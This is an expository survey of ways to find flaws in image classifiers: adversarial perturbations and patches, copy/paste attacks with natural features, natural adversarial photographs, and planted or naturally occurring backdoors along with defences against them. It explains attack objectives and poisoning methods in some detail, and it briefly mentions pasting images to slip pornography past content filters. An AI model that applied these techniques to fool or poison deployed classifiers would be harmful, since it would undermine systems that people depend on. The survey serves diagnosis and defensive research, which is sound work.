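# Searching natural images for adversarial features: copy/paste attacks, image retrieval and slice discovery

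## How image models are probed for flaws

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bee" or "toaster". Its developers usually judge it by its accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled photographs that were not used in training. Accuracy measures how often the classifier is wrong, but it doesn't show what in the pictures causes the errors, or what other errors the classifier would make on pictures outside the test set. So researchers also search for errors deliberately. Some manufacture an input, adjusting it by calculation until the classifier gets it wrong. Others look for real photographs that cause errors. They paste a piece of one photograph into another, retrieve pictures that the classifier gets wrong from collections of web images, or sort the errors a model already makes into groups that a person can describe.

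Making images that expose a model's flaws and searching for existing ones involve mostly the same tools. Much of the early work on both used classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation.

### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the previous ones. During training, an algorithm sets the weights used in these calculations. It compares the network's output with the correct label for many examples and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error.

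ResNet, the design that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, introduced, is typical of the classifiers in this literature. Most of its layers apply small filters at every position in the image. The final filters leave a coarse grid, 7 by 7 positions, with several hundred or a few thousand features measured at each position, and the network then averages each feature over the grid. What remains is a single list of numbers for the whole image: 512 of them in the 18-layer version, 2,048 in the 50-layer one. This is the penultimate layer. One more layer turns the list into class scores, also called logits. If $h$ is the list, the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum plus a constant:

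$$s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

A function called softmax converts the scores into confidences. It raises the constant $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. If a classifier with only three classes gives a picture the scores 2 for bee, 1 for fly and 0 for traffic light, the confidences are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Because the confidences always add up to 100 per cent, a picture that fits none of the classes still has the full 100 per cent spread over them. It also means that an attacker who wants the classifier to choose "fly" can either raise the score for fly or lower the score for bee.

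### Embeddings and similarity

Researchers call the list of numbers at the penultimate layer an embedding, and they compare the embeddings of two images to measure how similar the images are to that network. The last layer receives only the embedding, so two images with identical embeddings get identical scores, even if they look different to a person.

The usual measure of likeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when one draws them as arrows from the origin:

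$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the products, and the bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. Suppose two embeddings have only two numbers each, $a = (3, 4)$ and $b = (4, 3)$. The top is 12 + 12 = 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For $c = (5, 0)$, the similarity to $a$ falls to 15/25, or 0.6. An arrow twice as long as $a$ in the same direction, $(6, 8)$, has a similarity to $a$ of 1, although it lies further from $a$ than $b$ does. Cosine similarity therefore depends on the mix of features and not on their overall strength. That suits many searches, but a near-perfect match can still produce a different confidence.

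In nearest-neighbour retrieval, a researcher runs every image in a collection through the network and stores the embeddings. For each new query, the computer calculates its similarity to every stored embedding and returns the images with the highest values. Embedding the collection takes the most computation but happens only once, so each later query takes little. Retrieval can return only the kinds of pictures that the collection, or candidate pool, contains.

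A query need not be a picture. In 2021 the AI company OpenAI released CLIP, a model that places images and text in one embedding space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text, and both produce lists of the same length. In each training step the encoders process a batch of $N$ pairs, and the algorithm adjusts them to raise the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2 - N$ false ones. With the batch size of 32,768 that comes to more than a billion false pairings per step. (CLIP scales every embedding to length 1, so, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes, multiplying two lists entry by entry and summing already gives the cosine.)

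After training, CLIP's embeddings of a photograph of a cat and the phrase "a photo of a cat" are close together. CLIP can therefore classify images without further training, by embedding the class names and picking the one nearest to the image. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the accuracy of the original 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. CLIP is useful for the search methods mainly because a person can use it to find photographs that match a sentence, and a program can use it to find words that fit a group of photographs. However, images that are close together in CLIP's embedding space may not be close together in that of the model under test.

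### Images made to cause errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The term comes from work on ImageNet classifiers and handwritten digits by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ to the pixels that would produce that label:

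$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in general, so they minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's error with respect to the wrong label. The method worked on every image they tried. In their best-known illustration, the network labels a row of varied photographs "ostrich", and the changes are so faint that the figure shows them amplified tenfold. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained from scratch on entirely separate data.

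Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a cheaper method and an explanation. The gradient of the error gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would make the error grow. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in its harmful direction, all in one step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

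In this formula $J$ is the error, $\theta$ the network's weights and $y$ the correct label. Such small steps can have a large effect because they add up across the inputs. If a score is roughly a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have average size $m$, the step shifts it by $\epsilon m n$. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so a change too small to see at any one pixel can still shift the score a lot. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in the wrong answers, even though the digits were still readable.

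Computer-vision researchers often treated the distance between a network's features, or embeddings, as a stand-in for the difference a person would see. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that adversarial examples show where this fails, since two images that look the same to a person can belong to different classes in the network's representation. Theorists are still studying how general the problem is, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues for the claim in its title.

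Both of these methods are forms of pixel-space optimization: they change pixel values directly, by following gradients, until the model gives the output the attacker wants. So is the adversarial patch, but Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change should be hard to see. They replaced a part of the image outright with a small, conspicuous picture, and they wanted one picture that would work in any scene. Their objective is an average:

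$$\text{maximize over } p: \quad \underset{x,\,t,\,l}{\mathbb{E}} \; \log P\big(\hat{y} \mid A(p, t, x, l)\big)$$

The patch is $p$, the class the attacker wants is $\hat{y}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over random draws of the three quantities written beneath it. The operator $A$ applies a transformation $t$, such as rotation or resizing, to the patch and inserts it into the image $x$ at location $l$. In each round of training, the computer draws a photograph, a transformation and a location at random, inserts the patch, measures the logarithm of the confidence in $\hat{y}$, and adjusts the patch's pixels slightly to raise it. A pattern that depended on one background or position would do badly in most rounds, and the logarithm heavily penalizes confidences near zero, so training produces a pattern that works nearly everywhere.

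The patch also worked when printed. VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When Brown and colleagues placed a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster instead, which was far less effective than the optimized patches. They suggested that a classifier that must give a single label to a scene with several objects learns to label the most salient one, and that optimization can make a patch more salient than any real object.

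Three terms describe what an attack of this kind must achieve. A *targeted* attack must make the model predict a particular wrong class, called the target class, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any error. A *universal* attack uses the same patch or perturbation on every image, as the toaster sticker does. A *class-universal* attack has to work only on images from one source class, which is the true class of the attacked images. A patch that makes a model classify photographs of bees as flies can count as class-universal even if it has no effect on photographs of traffic lights.

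### Optimization as a way of looking inside

The calculations used to attack a model can also be used to study it. Feature visualization produces an image that strongly activates some part of a network, such as a neuron in a middle layer or the score for one class, to show what that part responds to. The computer starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) explains that, without constraints, this procedure produces fine-grained noise closely related to adversarial examples. Practitioners therefore penalize abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the image to keep its effect when it is shifted or rotated slightly. Olah and colleagues placed the options on a spectrum from unconstrained optimization to a plain search through real photographs, and they used optimization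 and photographs together. One neuron's synthetic image looked like the top of a dog's head, but a more varied set of synthetic images suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

A stronger constraint comes from an image generator, a second network that turns a list of numbers, its code, into a realistic picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, connected such a generator $G$ to the network under study and searched for the code $y$ that maximizes

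$$\Phi_h(G(y)) - \lambda \|y\|$$

where $\Phi_h$ is the activation of the chosen neuron and the second term keeps the code small. Gradients flow back from the neuron through the picture and the generator to the code, and only the code changes. This is generator-space optimization. It confines the search to pictures that the generator can draw, so the results have recognizable objects and textures where pixel-space results often have noise. The price, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, is doubt about which parts of the picture reflect the model and which the generator. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, later made adversarial patches this way, by altering a generator's inner activations.

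Nguyen and colleagues had considered searching real images for the ones that most activate a neuron, but gave reasons against it. The search needs images similar to the training data, which an outsider may not have, and many informative images may not exist in any collection. A real photograph also contains several things at once, so if a neuron responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, it is unclear whether the grass matters.

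### Flaws planted on purpose

Nobody has a complete list of a model's ordinary errors, so a diagnosis can't be checked against one. Trojans, also called backdoors, are an exception because someone plants them deliberately. *BadNets* (2017) described how a malicious party who trains a network for someone else can make it perform well on the customer's own validation images but misbehave when a particular feature, called the trigger, appears. In its main demonstration, a classifier of US street signs labelled stop signs as speed limits when they carried a special sticker. The backdoor could also survive retraining for another task, after which the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25 per cent on average. A researcher who plants a trojan knows the trigger and can check whether a diagnostic tool leads other people to it.

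### Found or made

An optimized patch and a piece of a real photograph can cause the same misclassification. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) introduced SNAFUE, an automated search for natural patches. The paper argued that people learn more about a flaw from natural features than from synthetic ones, and gave three reasons.

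First, synthetic features are often hard to describe, which makes them hard to act on. A perturbation, for example, may look like faint noise even when magnified.

Their second reason applies even when a synthetic patch shows something recognizable, such as coloured balls. Without further tests, nobody can tell whether the model responds to the balls or to some pattern in the patch that people do not notice, so a general rule about balls may be wrong.

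The third, they wrote, is that models in use often fail on unusual natural features or unusual combinations of them, and synthetic features lie outside the distribution of images in which those failures occur.

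## What counts as a natural adversarial feature

All three reasons favour natural features over synthetic ones, so it matters which features count as natural. A natural adversarial feature meets three conditions: it appears in real photographs, it pushes a model toward a wrong output, and people would not count it as evidence for that output. Each condition is difficult to apply to the pictures that searches return.

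### Three conditions and their hard cases

A natural adversarial feature must occur in real photographs, but the complete image containing it need not. For example, Casper and colleagues found that an ImageNet classifier tends to label photographs of envelopes "carton" when a picture of a cat is pasted into them. The cat meets the requirement because people photograph cats, even though hardly anyone has photographed an envelope with a small square cat on it. Requiring the whole image to exist somewhere would exclude every copy/paste attack. It would also limit the search to combinations that some collection happens to contain, which is the drawback Casper and colleagues saw in studying a model's errors on a fixed test set.

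Showing that a feature changes the output requires comparing the same image with and without that feature, but a patch usually contains several features. In one attack, Casper and colleagues looked for patches that would make the model mistake redbones, a breed of hound, for vizslas, another reddish-brown dog. The search returned a coherent set of pictures, several with brown animals, several with eyes and noses, and several with blue backgrounds or green grass. Inspection alone did not reveal which of these the attack depended on. Such a patch may well change the output, but that does not identify the feature responsible.

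The third condition requires human judgement. When the target was "Indian elephant" and the attacked images showed hippopotamuses, some of the patches the search returned were pictures of African elephants. Casper and colleagues had filtered out patches that the model itself classified as the target, but these got through. "Indian elephant" is the wrong label for an African elephant, but an understandable one. The result shows only that the classifier confuses two similar species, and Casper and colleagues counted it as a failure of their search.

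A fork is a less clear case. Suppose a fork in the picture raises a classifier's confidence in food classes. Forks do appear with food, and a person who saw one beside a blurred shape might reasonably guess that the shape was a meal. The fork is weak evidence of food, but people would not accept it outweighing something in plain view, such as when a classifier labels a clearly visible hammer as carbonara because a fork is next to it. Whether the fork counts as adversarial therefore depends on how heavily the model relies on it and on what else the picture shows.

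The cat on the envelope is the same sort of case. Casper and colleagues attributed that error to dataset bias, along with another in which young children make the model label tandem bicycles "tricycle". Both associations are probably true of the photographs that the model learned from, since cats do sit in cartons and small children do ride tricycles. The same classifier also connected black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. Casper and colleagues attributed these errors to the model's learned representations, which presumably treat quite different things as equivalent. Both sorts of error meet the definition. More photographs of cartons without cats might weaken the first sort, but it is much less obvious which photographs would correct the second.

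### A misclassified photograph is a whole input

Some photographs fool a model without anything pasted into them. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 of them in a test set called ImageNet-A. They picked 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be glaring, and downloaded photographs from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, where users label their own pictures. They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of every photograph, and discarded the photograph if the classifiers got any crop right or if either gave the correct class more than 15 per cent confidence. They then kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, so that a few common ones would not fill the set. Graduate students chose clear, single-class images from what remained. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 were left after the classifier filter and 1,452 after the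 limit on repeated confusions. The students chose 80 of these and could have chosen hundreds more with more time.

Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90 per cent of standard ImageNet photographs of these classes right. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch got 2.17 per cent right, while they put human accuracy at about 90 per cent. Model designs not used in the filtering also failed. Training the ResNet-50 on ten times as much labelled data raised its accuracy only to 11.41 per cent. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to small synthetic perturbations, but this resistance evidently did not carry over to these photographs, since a ResNet-50 trained this way got 1.68 per cent right, slightly less than the ordinary one.

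Much larger models have since closed the gap. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of image-and-text models trained on 5.4 billion captioned images in much the same way as CLIP. Without training on ImageNet labels, the largest model reached 92.6 per cent, slightly above the human estimate. The smallest, whose image encoder has about a twentieth as many parameters, reached 62.4 per cent.

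| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet-A (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.17 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base, a vision transformer | 28.2 | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Perception Encoder, smallest | 62.4 | *Perception Encoder* |
| CoCa | 90.2 | *Perception Encoder* |
| SigLIP2, largest | 90.5 | *Perception Encoder* |
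| Perception Encoder, largest | 92.6 | *Perception Encoder* |

Some of the gain may not be real. ImageNet-A came from public websites, and Li, Li and colleagues (2021) warned in *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* that training data collected from the internet may share its origin with the test images. Even so, the rise from 2 to over 90 per cent shows that "adversarial" describes a relation between a photograph and a particular model. A later model may easily classify a picture that a ResNet-50 got wrong in 2019.

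ImageNet-A also doesn't identify what in each photograph causes the error. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested colour, texture and background, among other things. They were able to test one image that a model had confidently labelled "banana". The model classified it correctly once they changed the colours, which suggests that colour caused the error. Most of the photographs have no such comparison. Across different frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted class changed between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel, and it would be hard to name one feature in the frames that resembles all three.

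Li and colleagues tested the background explanation on the whole set. They had noticed that ImageNet-A objects are often small, in cluttered scenes or in odd places, such as stingrays on the shore. One classifier classified a stingray as a volcano with 87.8 per cent confidence. For 100 random images, they mapped the regions that most affected the prediction. In about 70 per cent of the misclassified images, these regions lay entirely outside the object. They then put classifiers inside object detectors, which first propose regions and then classify each one separately. This raised the accuracy of ResNeXt-101 from 7.43 to 22.31 per cent at the same image size, and that of EfficientNet-B7, a stronger classifier, from 38.09 to 45.74 per cent. Backgrounds therefore matter, but they can't be the whole explanation, because classifiers still did much worse than people when Li and colleagues cropped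 the objects out by hand and removed the surroundings.

### A correlation is a property of the data

Pictures of shovels often contain snow. That is a fact about photographs, and one can measure it without owning a model. If $\phi$ stands for the presence of snow and $y$ for the label "shovel", the association in the data is

$$P(y \mid \phi) - P(y \mid \text{not } \phi)$$

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 snowy pictures in a dataset have the label "shovel", against 1 of every 1,000 other pictures. The association between snow and the label is then 4.9 percentage points. The influence of snow on a classifier is measured separately, as the average change in the classifier's confidence in "shovel" when somebody adds snow to a picture and changes nothing else. A classifier that has learned the shape of a shovel well may hardly change its output when snow is added. Researchers call a correlation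 spurious when it helps to predict labels in a dataset but has nothing to do with what makes the label correct. A model may or may not use such a correlation.

Hendrycks and colleagues believed that the classifiers of the time used many such cues. After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, they listed associations of snow with shovels, wood with nails, feeders with hummingbirds, and leafy branches with white-headed capuchins. These are good hypotheses, based on experienced observers' impressions and, for some examples, heatmaps. Showing that snow itself causes an error would still require adding it to images or removing it from them.

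Red cars push the classifier that Casper and colleagues studied toward "fiddler crab", even though nobody would expect photographs of red cars to contain an unusual number of fiddler crabs. An audit that only counted which objects appear together in the data would probably miss this flaw.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

A trojan is in a model because someone put it there, as in *BadNets*, which used stickers on stop signs as triggers. A trigger can be an ordinary object, so its appearance doesn't show whether it is natural. Researchers have used "natural backdoor" for cases in between, though not always with the same meaning.

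In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) wanted images for studying trojans whose triggers are physical objects. Creating such images by hand is slow, because it can take thousands of photographs. An earlier face recognition project needed more than 3,000 of people wearing triggers such as sunglasses. Large public datasets already contain many pictures with two or more objects, so Wenger and colleagues turned two of them into graphs: ImageNet and Open Images, a collection whose labels list every object in a picture. Each class is a point, and a line joins two classes that appear together, weighted by the number of images they share.

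A good trigger appears often and alongside many different classes, so it is central in the graph. Wenger and colleagues used four standard measures of centrality to find such triggers. They then took the classes directly connected to each trigger, ignored the weakest links among them, and selected the largest group they could find in which no two classes were still linked. If linked classes remained, a model might learn to associate the wrong object with the attacker's label. In Open Images, jeans were a usable trigger for skateboards, high heels, guitars, scarves and motorcycles.

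This doesn't make jeans a flaw in any model, because the attacker still has to relabel the pictures that show both jeans and, say, a guitar, and train a model on the false labels. Wenger and colleagues reported that models trained this way behave like those trained on hand-made trojan datasets. The trigger is natural in that it was already in the photographs, but the attacker plants its association with the output.

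Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, used "natural" nearly the other way round. They downloaded 56 models that other people had trained normally on clean data, 40 of them image classifiers, and looked for triggers that work anyway. A trigger had to satisfy four requirements. The model must be accurate on normal inputs; the trigger must cause a misclassification; the same transformation must work on most of the inputs under attack; and people must still put the altered input in its original class. For the simplest kind, a patch, they wrote the transformation as

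$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

where $x$ is the image, $\delta$ the trigger pattern and $m$ a mask, with $\odot$ multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel stays, and where it is 1 the pattern replaces it.

They found 315 such backdoors, at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted trojans found at most 65. One pattern, about 22 by 22 pixels or 0.9 per cent of the image, made a normal VGG16 classifier assign 93.82 per cent of the ImageNet validation images to the target class. A planted trigger they used for comparison covered 4.6 per cent of the image. They concluded that the main cause was the composition of the datasets, and that model design and training procedure also contributed. Retraining could remove the backdoors they studied while reducing accuracy by less than 2 per cent.

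The VGG16 trigger is natural only in that nobody planted it. It is a pattern of pixels that need not occur in any photograph. One of their text models offers a closer parallel to the cat on the envelope, because the trigger is an ordinary word and nobody tampered with the training. Adding "tomatoes" to film reviews could flip the model's judgement on 90 per cent of the test samples.

Tao and colleagues' fourth requirement, that people would still classify the altered input as before, is also weaker than the third condition of the definition. A person looking at a hippopotamus with an African elephant pasted into one corner might well say that the main subject is still a hippopotamus. The patch would then meet their requirement but not the third condition, because the elephant is a good reason to answer "elephant".

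### Whether a trigger can be told from a feature

The jeans and tomato examples suggest that only a trigger's history separates it from other features. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about detecting trojans in training data. Defenders have usually treated the attacker's examples as outliers. This works in classical statistics because statisticians know or assume how clean data are distributed, so they can be suspicious of a measurement far outside a bell curve, for example. But nobody has a comparable description of how photographs are distributed, and without one a planted trigger is another feature that some of the pictures have.

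Khaddaj and colleagues illustrated this with two examples. In the first, they added computer-generated hats to some of the cat pictures in ImageNet's training set and kept the label "cat". The pictures remained plausible and the labels correct, yet adding a hat to a picture of something else now pushed the trained model toward "cat". The second example needed no change to the training data. Inserting a small tennis ball into an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and they pointed out that the ball would count as a backdoor by most definitions. They also cited earlier work in which adding deer antlers to other images made classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

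The tennis ball and the antlers support the argument about detection, but neither is a natural adversarial feature, because a tennis ball is excellent evidence for "tennis ball" and antlers are good evidence for "deer". The hat fails as evidence for "cat", but it isn't natural because somebody planted it. Human judgement can thus separate reasonable features from unreasonable ones, but separating natural features from planted ones requires knowing how the data came about or making an assumption.

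Khaddaj and colleagues found that each existing defence they reviewed depends on an assumption. One is that poisoned examples form a separate cluster in a model's embeddings, but an attacker who knows this can design examples that don't. Another is that the trigger is small, which the hat is not. A third is that poisoned examples reduce accuracy on clean ones, which an attack can avoid by leaving the labels correct. A fourth group of defences relies only on features with many training examples, but models also need rare features to perform well.

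Their own assumption was that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They defined a feature as a function $\phi$ that gives 1 if the feature is present in an image and 0 if not. For a random training subset $S'$, let $|\Phi(S')|$ be the number of its images that have the feature, and let $f(z; S')$ measure how well a model trained on $S'$ does on an example $z$. Then

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(z; S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')| = k,\ z \notin S'\big], \qquad s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

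The first quantity is the model's average result on examples with the feature when it has trained on exactly $k$ other examples with that feature. The second, the strength, is how much one more example adds to that average. Suppose models trained on ten photographs of a rare dog breed recognize a new one 50 per cent of the time, and models trained on eleven do so 54 per cent of the time. The strength at $k = 10$ is then 0.04. For a feature like grass or sky, one more example would change almost nothing.

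To estimate these numbers for a planted red square, Khaddaj and colleagues added the square to 1 per cent of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, changed those pictures' labels, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. An approximation that needs less computation identified poisoned examples in a range of standard attacks. They defended the assumption by arguing that, if it were false, some other feature in the data would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defence would have no basis for picking out the planted one first. This reply is sensible for someone who wants to prevent attacks, whatever their source. It also implies that the method may flag a feature that was in the photographs from the start.

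Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) looked for such features in *Statistical Adversaries*. Earlier attacks generally used a model's responses to find harmful directions, meaning patterns of change to an input. Mandal and colleagues asked whether they could build such directions from the statistics of the source dataset, without optimizing against any model. They searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. With 1,000 classes and a great many possible patterns, some links are bound to be coincidences, so they used statistical controls to remove random correlations. They showed that the remaining signals directly and predictably alter what models output. The effects were more targeted than those of generic corruptions and transferred across model architectures.

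Mandal and colleagues took this to mean that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset rather than from the peculiarities of one model. Transfer alone would be weak evidence for this, since optimized adversarial examples also transfer between networks, but it is stronger here because the directions were derived from the data. The researchers recommended that dataset auditors treat spurious structure as something an attacker could exploit, as well as a source of bias. However, a direction derived from thousands of photographs may not look like anything recognizable. If nobody can see or name it, it would change the output without being a natural adversarial feature in the sense that matters for diagnosis.

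## Copy/paste attacks designed by hand, and what a successful paste proves

Copy/paste attacks need features that people can recognize. A classifier may also respond to patterns that nobody can name, but researchers can't go out and photograph those. Before SNAFUE automated the search, researchers designed these attacks by hand. They studied the inside of a network for signs of what it responded to, and hypothesized from these that some feature, such as the red stitching on a baseball, counted toward an unrelated class. They then pasted a photograph of the feature into a picture of something else and checked whether the label changed as they had predicted.

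Pasting matters because inspecting a network can easily produce a plausible explanation that still needs testing. Casper and colleagues had also questioned in 2021 whether the visible contents of synthetic patches cause the error. A photograph of a similar object contains no hidden pattern added by an optimizer, so if it causes the same error, the visible feature becomes the more likely explanation. Casper and colleagues also noted that people had used this trick to get pornographic images past content filters, by inserting smaller images into them.

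### Hypotheses from single neurons

The last layer of a classifier is a convenient place to look for possible copy/paste attacks. Each class score is a weighted sum of neuron activations, so a neuron with a large positive weight for "clean room" raises that score whenever it is active, regardless of what activated it. If a researcher finds that something unrelated to clean rooms activates the neuron, they can try pasting it into an image.

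Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, built such lists automatically. Their classifier was an 18-layer ResNet trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, so its classes were places like corridors and swimming holes and not the objects of ImageNet. For each of the 512 neurons in the final convolutional layer, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. They compared these regions with outlines that people had drawn around objects, parts and colours, covering 1,105 concepts in all. The measure was intersection over union:

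$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of pixels where the neuron is active, and $C$ is the set of pixels that show the concept. If $M$ has 100 pixels, $C$ has 150, and 50 belong to both, the value is 50/200, or 0.25.

One concept is often a poor description of a neuron, so Mu and Andreas joined concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Their search started from single concepts. At each step, it extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten best results. An earlier method had labelled one neuron "bullring". A longer formula described it as responding to sports fields in general, except football fields, and improved the match from 0.05 to 0.17. Across all the neurons, the average match rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, which still leaves a lot unexplained. Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 randomly chosen neurons and judged that 31 per cent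 responded to at least some unrelated things.

One neuron that contributed to the prediction "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Another neuron, which contributed to "swimming hole", responded to water that was not blue. When they made the water in a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". They also tested the edited pictures on three other networks trained on the same scenes. The blue water caused the same error in many of them, and Mu and Andreas took this as a sign of bias in the training photographs. The igloo did not, so they attributed that error to a quirk of one model.

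These are single examples without success rates, and Mu and Andreas warned against treating explanations of neurons as causal proof. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) also objected, in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, that these explanations cover only a neuron's highest activations. This matters for pasting because a small pasted object may activate a neuron only moderately, and the formula does not describe what the neuron responds to at that level.

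The vocabulary of a formula is limited to concepts that somebody has outlined in advance. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed this limit by describing neurons in ordinary phrases. Their method, MILAN, represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. To train it, they had people describe about 20,000 neurons, three people to each. From these descriptions one model learned $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would use the phrase $d$ for a set of regions $E$, and another learned $p(d)$, how common the phrase is for neurons in general. MILAN then chooses the phrase with the highest value of

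$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. The second term favours specific phrases over ones that would fit almost any neuron.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that neurons described with very dissimilar words would make a classifier easy to fool. They tested this on a neuron in an ImageNet ResNet-18 whose description mentioned both animals and vehicles. The neuron fed directly into the output layer and strongly influenced the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". They took three validation images that contained neither animals nor vehicles and crudely pasted the main object from another photograph into each. When they pasted in a military vehicle, for example, the classifier predicted "amphibian".

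They presented this as a label completely unrelated to the pasted object. But in ImageNet's list of classes, "amphibian" appears to mean the amphibious vehicle, not the animal. If so, the classifier confused two kinds of military-looking vehicle, an ordinary mistake like confusing an African elephant with an Indian one. Each attack also used a single source image, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such a paste would work.

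### Hypotheses from combinations of neurons

Classifiers usually use neurons in combination, so *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong et al., 2019) maps the combinations that occur in practice. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet training images through InceptionV1, the classifier that won the 2014 ImageNet competition, and recorded all of a layer's activations at one random position in each image. An algorithm placed similar lists of activations near each other on a flat map. The researchers then divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each, and used feature visualization to draw a small picture of each average.

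They also estimated how much each combination supports each class. For activations $h$ at one position and a class score $s_k$, the estimate is

$$h \cdot \nabla_h s_k$$

The formula multiplies each activation by its gradient, which is the rate at which the score would rise if that activation rose slightly, and adds up the results. In the middle of a network, this sum is only an approximation because several layers still separate the activations from the scores. To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the small pictures from left to right by how much more they supported one class than the other.

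In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like both a shark's mouth and a baseball. The same features seemed to detect both white teeth against pink flesh and red stitching on white leather. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball larger, the top label became "baseball".

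Carter and colleagues found a similar double use of features when they compared "snorkel" with "scuba diver". A round, shiny, metallic feature supported "scuba diver" but was most strongly linked to "steam locomotive", so the classifier was apparently using its locomotive features to recognize air tanks. When they compared "frying pan" with "wok", they found noodles on the wok side. Pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan was less effective at lowering the score of the original class, and they suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks. Noodles are thus a plausible clue that the classifier weighs too heavily, while a baseball is not a plausible clue for a shark.

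Of the early studies, only the one by Carter and colleagues reports success rates over many images. For each pair of classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the source class. The patches changed the label to the target class in about two out of five images, or about half when they chose the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each paste. They described optimized adversarial patches as far more reliable. They also warned that many comparisons of classes suggest no usable patch, and they tested only one model.

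### Hypotheses from generated patches

An activation atlas shows what distinguishes sharks from whales in general. An attack on pictures of whales needs a feature that, when added to a whale picture, makes the classifier label it "shark". This can differ from what the atlas shows, because a whale picture already contains much of what the classifier needs for that label. In 2021, Casper and colleagues trained synthetic patches on images of the source class so that the patches would contain whatever those images lacked.

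They started from BigGAN, a generator that draws pictures of ImageNet classes. An image generator builds its picture in stages, and they left its weights alone but changed the activations at one of its inner layers. (Small changes to its input also helped.)

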